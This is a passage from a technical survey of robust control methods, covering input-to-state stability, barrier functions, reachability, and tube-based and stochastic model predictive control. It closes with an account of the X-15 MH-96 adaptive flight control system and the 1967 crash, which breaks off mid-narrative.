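A linear system that is stable without disturbances stays well behaved with them. Dashkovskiy (2025), in *Introduction to input-to-state stability*, lists what this includes: solutions exist for all time and stay bounded, small disturbances have small effects, and the state returns to rest if the disturbance fades away. Nonlinear systems can lose all of these. Sontag (2021), in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, gives the example

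dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)d.

Without the disturbance d, the state decays exponentially. Now let d = (2t + 2)^(−1/2), which starts at about 0.71 and decreases to zero. From x = √2, the solution is x = (2t + 2)^(1/2), which grows without limit. Substituting this solution into the right side gives −(2t + 2)^(1/2) + (2t + 3)(2t + 2)^(−1/2) = (2t + 2)^(−1/2), which equals dx/dt.

The term x²d explains the growth. For a constant disturbance of 0.1, the right side is zero at x = 0.10 and x = 9.90. The state settles at 0.10 if it starts below 9.90 and grows without bound if it starts above. As the state gets larger, a smaller disturbance is enough to keep it growing, and the fading disturbance stays just above this shrinking threshold. A constant disturbance above 0.5 leaves no equilibrium. With d = 1, a state that starts at zero reaches infinity after about 2.4 units of time.

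Sontag (2002), in *A remark on the converging-input converging-state property*, proves that if the disturbance approaches zero and the trajectory stays bounded within the undisturbed system's region of attraction, the state must converge. If that region is the whole state space, a fading disturbance can prevent convergence only by making the state unbounded.

### The definition of input-to-state stability

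Sontag (1989), in *Smooth stabilization implies coprime factorization*, introduced the property that rules out such behaviour, input-to-state stability (ISS). A system has it if, for every starting state and every bounded disturbance,

|x(t)| ≤ max{β(|x(0)|, t), γ(‖d‖)}.

Here ‖d‖ is the largest size the disturbance reaches. The function β is of the same kind as before and describes the fading effect of the starting state. The function γ, called the gain, describes the lasting effect of the disturbance. It starts at γ(0) = 0 and increases without limit. In a stable linear system γ(r) is a constant times r, but in general it can be any function with these properties.

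The system dx/dt = −x³ + d is input-to-state stable, and V = x²/2 gives both functions. Its derivative is dV/dt = −x⁴ + xd. Whenever |x|³ is at least 2‖d‖, the term xd is at most x⁴/2, so dV/dt ≤ −x⁴/2. Solving that inequality for |x| gives

|x(t)| ≤ max{|x(0)| / √(1 + x(0)²t), (2‖d‖)^(1/3)}.

The gain is therefore at most (2r)^(1/3). The proof works with any factor above 1 in place of 2, but the factor cannot be below 1, since a constant disturbance d holds the state at d^(1/3). A disturbance of 1000 moves the state by only 10, but a disturbance of 0.001 moves it by 0.1, a hundred times its own size. No constant multiple of the disturbance bounds the state, so the gain is infinite in a theory that allows only constant gains.

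Engineers usually prove ISS without solving for the trajectory. They look for a V whose derivative satisfies

dV/dt ≤ −α(|x|) + σ(|d|),

where α and σ are increasing functions of the same type as γ. For dx/dt = −x³ + d, V = x²/2 satisfies this with α = |x|⁴/2 and σ = 0.6|d|^(4/3). Sontag and Yuan Wang proved in 1995 that every ISS system has such a function, as Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, reports. For the system with the term x²d, then, a longer search for a better V would be pointless.

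ISS is also equivalent to having a kind of stability margin, meaning that the system stays stable under every state-dependent disturbance no larger than some function ρ(|x|) that increases from zero without limit. For dx/dt = −x³ + d, a margin of |x|³/2 works. This margin is very large far from rest but tiny near it. An error of d = 0.01x is enough to make the resting point unstable, although a state that starts near it moves only as far as ±0.1.

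### Redesigning a controller

The unstable example comes from a common design method. Suppose the plant is dx/dt = x + (x² + 1)(u + d), where u is the control input and d is an error in the actuator. The controller u = −2x/(x² + 1) cancels the nonlinearity and leaves dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)d. Sontag changes the controller to u = −2x/(x² + 1) − x, which gives

dx/dt = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)d.

Whenever |x| ≥ |d|, the derivative of V = x²/2 is at most −x², so the state ends up no larger than the largest disturbance. The redesigned controller uses more control effort than the cancelling one, applying an input of −10.2 instead of −0.2 at x = 10. Sontag proved more generally in 1989 that if some smooth feedback stabilizes a system whose inputs enter linearly, as u does here, another feedback makes the system ISS with respect to actuator disturbances.

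### Small gain for nonlinear systems

A disturbance that depends only on the current state cannot represent actuator lag or a bending structure, because these have states of their own. The two extra poles in the plant of Rohrs and colleagues are an example. Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994), in *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications*, treat such dynamics as a second system in a loop with the modelled one. Let x be the modelled state and z the hidden one, with

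dx/dt = f(x, z), dz/dt = q(z, x).

Suppose each system is ISS when the other's state is its disturbance, with gain γ₁ from z to x and γ₂ from x to z. The whole loop is then stable if

γ₁(γ₂(s)) < s for every s > 0,

with a little room to spare, which the theorem expresses through two extra functions. If both gains are constants, this is the linear condition that their product be below 1.

As an example, suppose the disturbance d in dx/dt = −x³ + d is a hidden state z, with dz/dt = −z + cx³ and c positive. Then γ₂(s) = cs³ and γ₁(s) is just above s^(1/3), so the condition holds if c < 1. This limit is exact, because small deviations grow when c > 1. If the hidden dynamics are dz/dt = −z + cx instead, the combined gain is about (cs)^(1/3), which is below s only when s > √c. Jiang and colleagues also cover this case, proving "practical" stability, which means that the state stays bounded and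 ends up in a neighbourhood of the resting point. The loop does no better than that here, because the resting point is unstable and there are two others, at x = ±√c.

They also show that a designer can shape γ₁. For dx/dt = u + z and a hidden system with gain γ₂(s) = s³, the controller u = −kx gives γ₁(s) = s/k, and the condition fails for s above √k. With u = −x − 2x³, the condition holds for every s. The controller never measures z, and the designer doesn't need to know the hidden system's equations or how many states it has. The designer does need to know that the hidden system is ISS and to have a bound on its gain function. The theorem does not provide that bound, which is the error bound in this method.

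### Control Lyapunov functions

So far V has served to check a given controller. A control Lyapunov function is a V for which, at every state other than rest, some input makes V fall. For dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, let a be the rate of change of V without control and b the rate added per unit of input. The requirement is that a < 0 wherever b = 0. Zvi Artstein proved that a smooth function of this kind implies a stabilizing feedback, and Sontag (1989), in *A 'universal' construction of Artstein's theorem on nonlinear stabilization*, gave an explicit formula for one:

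u = −(a + √(a² + b⁴))/b where b ≠ 0, and u = 0 elsewhere.

With this input, V changes at the rate −√(a² + b⁴), which is negative away from rest.

A robust control Lyapunov function, a concept that Randy Freeman and Petar Kokotović developed in the 1990s, adds a bounded disturbance. At every state outside a small neighbourhood of rest, a single input must make V fall for every disturbance in the assumed set. In the plant of the previous example, suppose |d| ≤ 1. The worst disturbance pushes away from zero with full strength, and the controller

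u = −2x/(x² + 1) − sign(x)

outweighs it, so V = x²/2 falls at least at the rate x². In practice, engineers replace the jump in sign(x) with a steep slope, and the state then settles close to zero instead of exactly at zero.

### Barrier functions

Safety is a different requirement from stability. A car has to stay on the road but doesn't have to return to any particular point on it. Let h(x) be positive inside the safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. The function h is a control barrier function if at every state some input achieves

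dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α increases and α(0) = 0. The safety margin h may then shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. A safety filter takes the input that another controller proposes and applies the nearest input that satisfies the inequality. Some researchers propose similar filters for AI agents, which the section on conservative world models covers.

Suppose a robot moves along a line with dx/dt = u and a wall stands at x = 1. With h = 1 − x and α(h) = h, the filter limits the speed to u ≤ 1 − x. If the motors add an error d, the robot can end up at 1 + d, beyond the wall.

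The usual remedy is to require more than the inequality does. Let y be the strength with which the input affects h. An actuator error of size up to D can reduce dh/dt by at most yD, so the designer adds a term ρ(y) to the right side of the inequality to make up for it. The choice of ρ determines the kind of guarantee:

| Added term | For actuator errors up to D |
|---|---|
| γ₁y | h stays nonnegative if D ≤ γ₁; no guarantee otherwise |
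| γ₂y² | α(h) stays above −D²/(4γ₂), for every D |
| γ₁y + γ₂y² | h stays nonnegative if D ≤ γ₁; otherwise α(h) stays above −(D − γ₁)²/(4γ₂) |

Control theorists call the guarantee in the second row input-to-state safety. It keeps the state inside an enlarged region whose size depends on the error, but it doesn't guarantee that the state stays in the original region, even when the error is small. The third row comes from *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025), which calls h with such a term a robust control barrier function. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 and α(h) = h, an error of 1 doesn't let h fall below 0, an error of 1.5 allows it to fall to −0.06, and an error of 3 allows −1.

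Their main concern is a controller that acts on an estimate of the state. If the estimate is off by at most δ, the input differs from the intended one by a limited amount, so they treat the estimation error as an actuator error. For a controller that is only assumed continuous, they prove that there are two thresholds for δ. Below the lower threshold, the original region stays safe. Between the two, an enlarged region stays safe. Above the upper threshold, the theorem gives no guarantee. Another result removes the upper threshold if the controller's output changes at most in proportion to the change in the state. The designer can build the controller without knowing δ, but needs it to work out which guarantee applies.

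They tested the design in simulation on a wheeled robot in a corridor, with a target path that partly ran through the walls. An artificial error made the robot's position look safer than it was. The ordinary barrier function let the robot leave the safe region at errors as small as 0.1. The version with only the y² term also failed at every error of 0.1 or more, though more mildly. With both terms, the robot stayed safe until the error passed a threshold. But at γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 and an error of 0.1, it kept to the middle of the corridor instead of following the path. Larger γ values can also lower the threshold, because they make the controller react more sharply to errors in the estimate.

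### Safety as a game

A barrier function protects the region its designer chose, which may be much smaller than necessary. Reachability analysis computes the largest region that a controller can keep safe against every disturbance within a bound. It treats the problem as a game in which the controller tries to preserve the safety margin and the disturbance tries to reduce it. If g(x) is the current margin, negative in failure states, the worst margin m(x) that the controller can guarantee from now on satisfies the Isaacs equation

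m(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of m(next state) }.

The disturbance is chosen after the control input and can depend on it. The largest safe region is the set of states where m(x) ≥ 0. A computer can solve the equation on a grid, but with 100 points per state variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 grid points and one with 36 variables needs 10⁷².

*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the margin m is a robust barrier function in discrete time and approximates it with reinforcement learning. One neural network learns the margin that results from each combination of state, input and disturbance. A second learns to choose inputs and a third to choose disturbances. The third learns faster so that it stays close to the worst response, and further training prepares it for many different controllers.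 While the system runs, the filter picks the input closest to the proposed one that preserves a chosen part of the margin against the disturbance the third network predicts. The method requires a simulator but not the system's equations.

Their first test is a pendulum that fails when it tilts more than 60° from upright, with control input limited to 20 units and disturbance force to 2. An energy balance shows that a controller can save a pendulum that passes through upright at up to about 3.0 rad/s. The safe region from a barrier function that Oh and colleagues derived by hand allows 0.98 rad/s, and the region from a heuristic barrier function in earlier work allows 0.5. The learned safe region nearly matches the one computed on a grid. They started 20 trajectories near the edge of each region and applied a numerically computed worst-case disturbance, and none of the trajectories failed.

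The second test is a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. An adversary pushes it with up to 50 newtons anywhere on its body. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 16% with no filter, in 38% with a filter that intervenes only at the last moment, and in 100% with the new filter. The test favours the new filter because the adversary was the same network that the filter uses to predict disturbances. Even a filter that failed in 5% of runs would have an 8% chance of passing all 50. The theorem for the exact m doesn't carry over to the networks, for which Oh and colleagues prove robustness only against disturbance policies close to the learned one. They recommend checking the result separately.

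### Guarantees with and without a bound

The two kinds of guarantee can be compared directly on the plant dx/dt = x + (x² + 1)(u + d). The table shows where the state settles under a constant disturbance if it starts at zero.

| Disturbance | Controller designed for disturbances up to 1 | ISS controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | grows without limit | 1.54 |
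| 10 | grows without limit | 9.90 |

The first controller completely removes disturbances up to its bound, which the ISS controller never does. Beyond the bound, the first controller's proof doesn't apply, and the outcome depends on details outside it. At a disturbance of 1.4, the first controller still does better than the ISS controller if the state starts at zero, but the state grows without limit if it starts above 2. Adding −x to the first controller combines the two, so the state returns to zero for disturbances up to 1 and, for larger ones, ends up no larger than the excess above 1. Nanayakkara and colleagues obtain the same combination for barrier functions by adding their two terms.

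Reachability's guarantee holds only for disturbances up to a set bound, and because it certifies the largest possible region, states at the edge have no margin against larger ones. A pendulum that passes through upright at 2.9 rad/s is inside the region for forces up to 2. A constant force of 4 would lower the maximum recoverable speed at upright to about 2.7 rad/s, so no controller with the same motor could recover the pendulum.

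The ISS guarantee covers disturbances of every size only because the model allows inputs of every size. If the actuator in the example can deliver at most 5 units, no controller can stop a constant disturbance above 5 from driving the state to infinity. Nanayakkara and colleagues face the same limit, since a barrier function is guaranteed to have a robust version only if the inputs are unlimited. On a real machine, even a guarantee that degrades gradually therefore holds only up to a certain disturbance size, which is determined by the actuator's strength.

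## Robust and tube-based model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) accounts for the actuator's limited strength each time it computes an input. At each time step the controller measures the state and uses the nominal model to plan inputs for the next N steps, where N is called the horizon. It applies the first input, discards the rest and plans again from the next measurement. Mayne (2015), in *Robust and Stochastic MPC*, names the process industries as the method's largest users. Their planning problems can have hundreds of states and thousands of constraints.

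Write x⁺ for the state one step after x, and let the nominal model be x⁺ = f(x, u). The computer chooses u₀, …, u_{N−1} to minimize

ℓ(x₀, u₀) + … + ℓ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + V_f(x_N),

where ℓ is the cost of one step and V_f the cost of the final state. Every planned state must lie in a permitted set X, every input in a permitted set U, and the final state in a smaller terminal set X_f.

Without the terminal set X_f, a plan could lead to a dead end. A car that plans only three seconds ahead might reach the third second too close to a wall to stop. Inside X_f, a simple known controller keeps the state in X_f forever and respects all the limits. If the model is exact, one step takes the car to the second state of its plan. The rest of the old plan, followed by one step of the terminal controller, is then a valid new plan. So if the first planning problem has a solution, every later one does too,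 a property called recursive feasibility. With a suitable V_f, the cost of the best plan also falls by at least ℓ(x, u) at each step, so this cost serves as a Lyapunov function.

### A stable loop with no robustness

Both arguments assume that the plant reaches exactly the state the nominal model predicted. *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004) showed that an arbitrarily small disturbance can destabilize a loop that is stable when the plant matches the model.

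A system with two state variables shows how this can happen:

x₁⁺ = x₁(1 − u), x₂⁺ = |x|u, with u between 0 and 1.

The distance from zero is |x|, the stage cost is |x|², and the plan must reach zero in two steps. If x₁ = 0, the input u = 0 reaches zero in one step. From any other state, the only valid plan is u = 1, which leads to (0, |x|), followed by u = 0. The controller therefore brings every state to zero within two steps in the model.

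If a disturbance adds a tiny amount ε to x₁ at each step, the state that should have been (0, r) is (ε, r), so the controller has to use u = 1 again. The next state is (ε, √(r² + ε²)), slightly farther from zero than before. This repeats forever, however small ε is. The optimal cost jumps from r² at (0, r) to about 2r² at (ε, r). A horizon of three steps removes the jump, because the plan can start with u close to 0, which takes (ε, r) to within ε of zero. In an earlier conference paper, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control*, Grimm, Messina and colleagues (2003) traced such failures to state constraints, or to terminal constraints combined with short horizons.

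Linear models with quadratic costs and linear constraints have a continuous optimal cost, which ensures some robustness. But a controller can be robust even when its optimal cost jumps. In *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC*, Allan and Rawlings (2018) prove this for the system x₁⁺ = x₁ + u, x₂⁺ = x₂ + u³ with a horizon of three. The optimal cost jumps along the curve x₂ = x₁³/9, which extends to the target. Yet one move takes every state into a region that the curve never enters, and the gap between the region and the curve widens with distance from the target. A small disturbance therefore cannot push the state across the curve, except near the target, where the jump is also small.

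Results of this kind apply to "sufficiently small" disturbances. An engineer who expects disturbances of up to 0.1 needs a method that takes that bound as given.

### Planning for every disturbance

The rest of this section uses a scalar system:

x⁺ = x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1, |x| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 0.5.

Min-max MPC chooses the plan with the lowest worst-case cost among those that respect the limits for every permitted disturbance. If the plan is a single list of inputs, the uncertainty grows by 0.1 per step. After ten steps it fills the whole allowed range from −1 to 1, so no such plan can be longer than ten steps. Yet the simple rule u = −x/2 keeps the system within its limits indefinitely.

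Planning a single list of inputs is too pessimistic because the controller will see each disturbance before choosing the next input. A better plan contains a separate input for every possible history of disturbances, which produces a scenario tree. For linear systems with convex limits, the tree only has to include the extreme disturbances. The scalar system has two per step, which gives 1024 branches after ten steps and over a million after twenty. With two independent disturbances there are four extremes per step, and a horizon of 21 gives about 4.4 trillion branches. For nonlinear systems the extremes may not be the worst cases, and Mayne notes that the number of disturbance sequences to check can be infinite.

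### The tube

Mayne, Seron and Raković (2005), in *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances*, avoid the tree by splitting the work. The planner works with a nominal state z and input v that obey z⁺ = Az + Bv without any disturbance. A fixed feedback gain K corrects the difference between the plant and the plan:

u = v + K(x − z).

The error e = x − z is the difference between the real state and the planned one. Subtracting the nominal equation from the true one gives e⁺ = (A + BK)e + w. This equation doesn't depend on the plan, so the designer can bound the error before the controller runs. The bound is an invariant set E, which means that an error that starts in E stays in E under every permitted disturbance. The real state then stays within E of the planned one, and the copies of E around the planned states form the tube.

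For the scalar system with K = −0.5, the error obeys e⁺ = 0.5e + w. Its size is at most 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2, so the correction is at most 0.1. To keep the real state within 1 and the real input within 0.5, the plan must keep |z| ≤ 0.8 and |v| ≤ 0.4. Reducing the limits this way is called constraint tightening.

At each step the computer chooses the inputs v₀, …, v_{N−1} and the starting point z₀, which must lie within E of the measured state. For linear models this is a quadratic program only slightly larger than that of ordinary MPC. If x = 1, the only valid starting point is z₀ = 0.8. With a cost that weighs state and input equally, the plan begins with v₀ = −0.4. The applied input is then −0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.5, which is the limit, and the next state lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

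The proof of recursive feasibility now works for the real plant. Suppose the plan z₀, …, z_N with inputs v₀, …, v_{N−1} is valid at x.

1. The next real state x⁺ lies within E of z₁, because E is invariant. So z₁ is a valid starting point for the next plan.
2. The states z₁, …, z_N and inputs v₁, …, v_{N−1} still satisfy the tightened limits, which have not changed.
3. The terminal controller supplies one more input and keeps the nominal state inside the terminal set.

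The shifted plan is therefore valid whatever the disturbance was, and its cost is lower than the old plan's by at least ℓ(z₀, v₀). The planned states converge to zero, and the real state converges to E. Once the real state is inside E, the optimal planned state and input are zero, so the controller reduces to u = Kx.

### The price of the tube

The loss from tightening depends on the correcting feedback. In the scalar example, K = −1 would cancel each error in one step, so |e| would never exceed 0.1. The correction would still be at most 0.1, and the plan could use states up to 0.9 instead of 0.8.

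Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, use a linear program to choose feedback that keeps the tube small relative to the limits. Their example has two states with upper limits of 1.85 and 2, an input limit of 2.4 and disturbances of up to 0.5 on each state. The feedback they report gives a tube that extends 0.925 in the first state and 1.0 in the second, so even with this optimized tube the plan may use only half of each upper limit. The feedback correction can use up to 0.88 of the 2.4 input limit, which leaves about 1.52 for the plan.

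Treating a model error as a disturbance can make the tube wider than necessary. Suppose the real input is 10% stronger than the model's. The extra push is at most 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so a designer could cover it by raising the disturbance bound from 0.1 to 0.15. The plan would then have to keep |z| ≤ 0.7 and |v| ≤ 0.35 at all times, although the extra push reaches 0.05 only when the input is at its limit.

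### If the bound is false

Suppose the designer keeps the bound of 0.1, but the disturbance can reach 0.15. The error can then reach 0.15/0.5 = 0.3. If the target is zero, this does little harm, because the state stays within 0.3 of it, far from the limits. But many processes run best close to a limit. Let the plan hold z at 0.8 with v = 0, and let the disturbance push upwards with constant strength:

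| Step | State if w = 0.1 | State if w = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.950 | 1.025 |
| 3 | 0.975 | 1.063 |
| Long run | 1.000 | 1.100 |

The last column assumes that the controller keeps following the fixed plan. The state exceeds its limit at the second step and approaches 1.1. If the controller instead replans at each step, its optimization has no solution at x = 1.025, because the plan would have to start at a point within 0.2 of the state and no larger than 0.8. The theory then doesn't determine which input to apply.

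Mayne reports that the process industry avoids hard limits on the state because unmodeled factors can make the optimization problem unsolvable, and the plant then needs a separate recovery mechanism. Engineers there use soft limits, which the plan may exceed at a large penalty. The optimization then always has a solution, but it no longer guarantees that the state stays within the limits.

Unmodeled dynamics can break the guarantee even if the outside disturbance stays within its bound. Suppose each input takes effect one step late. With K = −0.5 the error obeys e⁺ = e − 0.5e₋₁ + w, where e₋₁ is the error one step earlier. The loop is still stable, but disturbances of at most 0.1 can produce an error of 0.33, so a plan held at 0.8 allows the state to reach 1.13. With K = −1, the gain that gave the narrower tube, the undisturbed error oscillates forever without shrinking. Choosing the gain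 to optimize the tube on the nominal model therefore leaves no margin against this delay. Treating the delay as a disturbance would not work here, because its effect is the difference between two successive inputs. That difference can be as large as 1, which is ten times the assumed bound and too large for any tube to fit.

### Nonlinear tubes

In a nonlinear system, the error equation depends on the current point of the planned trajectory, so the tube changes shape along it. One approach linearizes the model and adds the linearization error to the disturbance. *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (2026) states that a single invariant set must then absorb both. This condition is circular, because a wider set allows a larger linearization error, which requires a wider set.

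In the scalar example, if the linearization adds an error of up to qe², then |e⁺| ≤ 0.5|e| + qe² + 0.1. The set |e| ≤ s is invariant if qs² − 0.5s + 0.1 ≤ 0. The smallest such s is 0.2 for q = 0, as before, and about 0.28 for q = 0.5. Above q = 0.625 the inequality has no solution, so the method gives no tube.

Mayne also describes replacing the fixed gain K with a second MPC. The first MPC computes a central path under tightened limits. The second also plans on the nominal model, but its cost penalizes distance from the central path. Its optimal cost V satisfies V⁺ ≤ γV + c|w|, with γ below 1, so V eventually settles below about c|w|/(1 − γ). The tube is the set of states where V is below this bound. Because the constants are hard to compute, Mayne suggests choosing the tightening offline, for example by simulating many random disturbances, which guarantees the state limits only with a stated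 probability.

*Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) instead optimizes the correcting feedback along with the plan at every step. The guarantee still depends on an assumed bound on the disturbance, which may vary with the state and input.

### Chance constraints

Stochastic MPC assumes a probability distribution for the disturbance and requires each state limit to hold with probability at least 1 − ε. In the scalar example, suppose w is uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1 and independent from step to step. In the long run the error has a standard deviation of 0.067 and stays below about 0.11 95% of the time. A plan that has to respect the upper limit 95% of the time can therefore go up to 0.89 instead of 0.8. If the disturbance pushes in the same direction for many steps, as in the table, the independence assumption is false and the 95% figure is no longer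 valid.

Gaussian disturbances also cause difficulty because they are unbounded. The state will eventually leave any terminal set, so the proof of recursive feasibility fails. Mayne considered the problem unresolved in 2015. He also points out that input limits must hold with certainty, because a valve cannot open beyond its stop, although some of the literature ignores this requirement.

Mayne (2019), in *Robust and Stochastic MPC; what is the correct formulation?*, questions whether the planner should restart from the measured state. In the simplest method, the nominal path starts at the first measurement and uses no later ones, so only the gain K reacts to disturbances. The error starts at zero, so the tightening can also start at zero and grow, in the scalar example, through 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175 towards 0.2. Restarting from each measurement makes the nominal path random, which requires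 stricter limits and makes convergence harder to prove. Mayne argues that the simple method minimizes the expected cost from the initial state, but concedes that restarting may give a lower cost for the disturbances that actually occur.

### Mayne's doubts

Mayne, one of the inventors of tube MPC, argued in a 2015 paper that much research on robust and stochastic MPC is too complex for the industries that use MPC most. Process plants differ from one another, and their operators, who are not control experts, have to maintain the controller and understand its predictions. He describes a modest problem as having 150 states, 50 inputs and 50 limits on outputs. Ordinary MPC on a problem of this size already has to keep the horizon at ten steps or fewer, and planning against several thousand sampled disturbances would produce roughly 100,000 constraints. He also quotes Murray Wonham's 1969 warning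 that modelling the randomness brings only marginal gains unless disturbances are very large, in which case "the system is useless anyway".

The criticism applies less to linear tube MPC, whose online problem is barely larger than that of ordinary MPC. Mayne himself recommends ordinary MPC with tightened limits, using extensive offline computation to decide how much to tighten them. McAllister and Rawlings (2023) support a similar position in *The Stochastic Robustness of Nominal and Stochastic Model Predictive Control*. They prove that a constraint-tightened controller, an idealized version of tube MPC, is robust in all three senses they consider, two of them stochastic, and that ordinary MPC is too if the disturbances are small enough.

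*Tube-based robust nonlinear model predictive control of anaerobic co-digestion* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a simulation of tanks in which microbes turn waste into biogas. The simulated microbes grew more slowly than the controller's model assumed. The tube controller struggled to outperform ordinary nonlinear MPC with tightened, soft limits, and it could narrow the tube only by following the desired methane output less closely. The test covered only one process, and the ordinary controller already included the tightening that Mayne recommends.

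### Where the disturbance bounds come from

The tube's guarantee depends on the disturbance bound, which recent designs obtain in different ways. *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (2025) describes a tube controller for a two-wheeled inverted pendulum, a vehicle that balances on its axle. The design assumes that the disturbance is equivalent to at most 0.075 volts at the input. A semidefinite program then searches for the feedback and error set that tighten the constraints least. At 7.5 volts, a 1% error in motor strength would use up the whole allowance, leaving no margin for other disturbances such as bumps in the floor.

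*Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026) takes its bound for a combustion engine from historical data. It compares a tube controller with one that enforces chance constraints for a whole set of probability distributions. Over 60 simulated runs, the variance of combustion timing was 2.43 with the tube controller and 2.26 with the other. The tube controller also kept the average timing above its target and broke the two timing limits at rates of 2.07% and 0.77%. Both rates should be zero with hard limits and a true bound, so either the limits were soft or the simulated engine departed from the assumptions behind the tube.

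Other designs compute the disturbance set from measurements. *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026), for example, computes it from a bound on the identified model's error. Still others start with a rough set and refine it, as in *Safe Navigation with Zonotopic Tubes* (2025).

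## The X-15 crash of 1967

The methods described so far fix the controller and the error bound before the machine runs. The MH-96, a flight control system that the US Air Force ordered in 1959 and Honeywell built, instead raised its own gain in flight until the aircraft was on the verge of instability. It flew on one of the three X-15s, rocket-powered research aircraft that could leave the atmosphere. In November 1967 that aircraft broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Later analyses point to something the designers had left out of their model, although popular accounts attribute the crash to the adaptive system.

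### How the MH-96 set its gain

A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at 45,000 feet. The aircraft climbed under rocket power, then glided to a landing about 12 minutes after release. Its control surfaces had almost no effect at the top of the climb and became powerful within seconds during re-entry, so a gain that suited one phase could be far too high or too low for another.

The MH-96 computed the rotation rate that an ideal aircraft would produce in response to the pilot's stick movement, using a first-order lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. It multiplied the difference between this rate and the measured one by a variable gain and sent the result to the servos that drove the control surfaces. A device called the gain changer adjusted the gain, using a filter that passed only signals near the frequency at which the servo loop would start to oscillate. The gain changer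 raised the gain if the oscillation was smaller than a preset size and lowered the gain if it was larger.

On the example plant of Rohrs and colleagues, such a device would hold k close to 17.0 and let the loop oscillate slightly at 16.1 rad/s. If the plant's gain doubled, the oscillation would grow and the device would reduce k to about 8.5. The designer would not need to know the plant's gain in advance, but the loop would always operate with almost no gain margin. *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, Thompson and Welsh's 1970 account from NASA's Flight Research Center, describes the servo loop this way.

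### The flight record

The MH-96 flew 65 times, starting in December 1961. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports only two lasting failures, one of which the pilot noticed. The aircraft responded to the stick in nearly the same way at almost all flight conditions. Designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data beforehand, and the system compensated for changes to the aircraft, such as a coating that thickened one side of the tail by an inch. On a simulator, it kept the X-15 flyable when engineers altered the aerodynamics so much that a pilot lost control without it.

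Pilots rated the system clearly better than the fixed-gain system of the other X-15s only in thin air, mainly during re-entry. They rated the two about the same for the rest of the flight, because a pilot cannot feel the difference between two well-damped responses.

The summary of the NASA report lists two drawbacks, both of which appeared on the last flight. Pilot commands and stray signals could lower the gain at bad moments. The gain could also rise above its critical value, where mechanical nonlinearities and electrical saturation produced growing oscillations.

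### Actuators with a speed limit

The second drawback arose largely from the hydraulic actuators, which could move the horizontal tail at no more than 26 degrees per second. Commanding a faster movement causes what engineers call rate saturation. Rate saturation delays a wave, whereas the saturation in the section on integral quadratic constraints only cuts off its top.

Suppose the command is a sine wave whose steepest slope is m times the actuator's rate limit. If m is above about 1.9, the actuator always moves at full speed, and its output is a triangular wave that reverses whenever it meets the command. The output reaches only π/(2m) of the command's amplitude, and its peaks lag the command's by arccos(π/(2m)), which is 38° for m = 2 and 58° for m = 3. No linear model can represent this lag, because it grows with the size of the oscillation.

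In the example plant, a rate-limited actuator can keep an oscillation going by itself if, at some frequency,

Re L(jω) ≈ −π²/8 ≈ −1.23.

This first happens at k of about 7.8, or 7.6 if the higher harmonics of the triangular wave are included. At k = 10 the linear analysis gives a gain margin of 1.7, and the loop settles after a small disturbance, but a large enough one leaves it oscillating at about 3.8 rad/s. A device that holds k near 17 would leave the loop constantly at risk of such an oscillation. To stop it, the device would have to cut k below 7.6, although it is designed on the assumption that any k below 17 is stable.

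Honeywell and NASA knew about the rate limit before the first flight. When they connected the MH-96 to a ground simulator, its servos moved faster than the actuators could follow and shook the pilot's controls, so engineers slowed the servos down. Late in development, the X-15's ordinary damping system made the horizontal tail vibrate at its structural resonance. The MH-96 had much higher gains, so it needed a deep notch filter, which blocks a narrow band of frequencies. The filter also delayed signals at lower frequencies, which caused limit cycles, self-sustaining oscillations of fixed size. The engineers settled for a weaker filter and a lower range of gains.

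The X-15 also used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so an actuator saturated by pitch commands had no capacity left for roll. The NASA report describes two flights on which the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll for this reason. The gain changer made the problem worse because large, slow signals saturated the electronics and hid the small oscillation the filter was supposed to pass. As a result, the gain rose above its critical value instead of falling.

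### Flight 3-65

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstructed the flight of 15 November 1967 for NASA. The B-52 released the X-15 at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip pod began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for 2 minutes and 46 seconds. NASA had not required environmental tests of the equipment because it was not considered critical to flight.

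Some of the electrical noise fell within the band that the gain changer's filter passed, so the gain changer repeatedly cut the gain, as it would have for an oscillating loop. In the atmosphere this would hardly have mattered, because the X-15 flew acceptably at minimum gain. But the MH-96 also used the gain to decide when to switch on the reaction controls, the small rockets that turn the aircraft where the air is too thin for its control surfaces. According to Thompson and Welsh, the rockets switched on when the average gain rose to 90% and off when it fell to 60%. They were therefore off for most of the flight above the atmosphere, and Adams had no cockpit indication of this.

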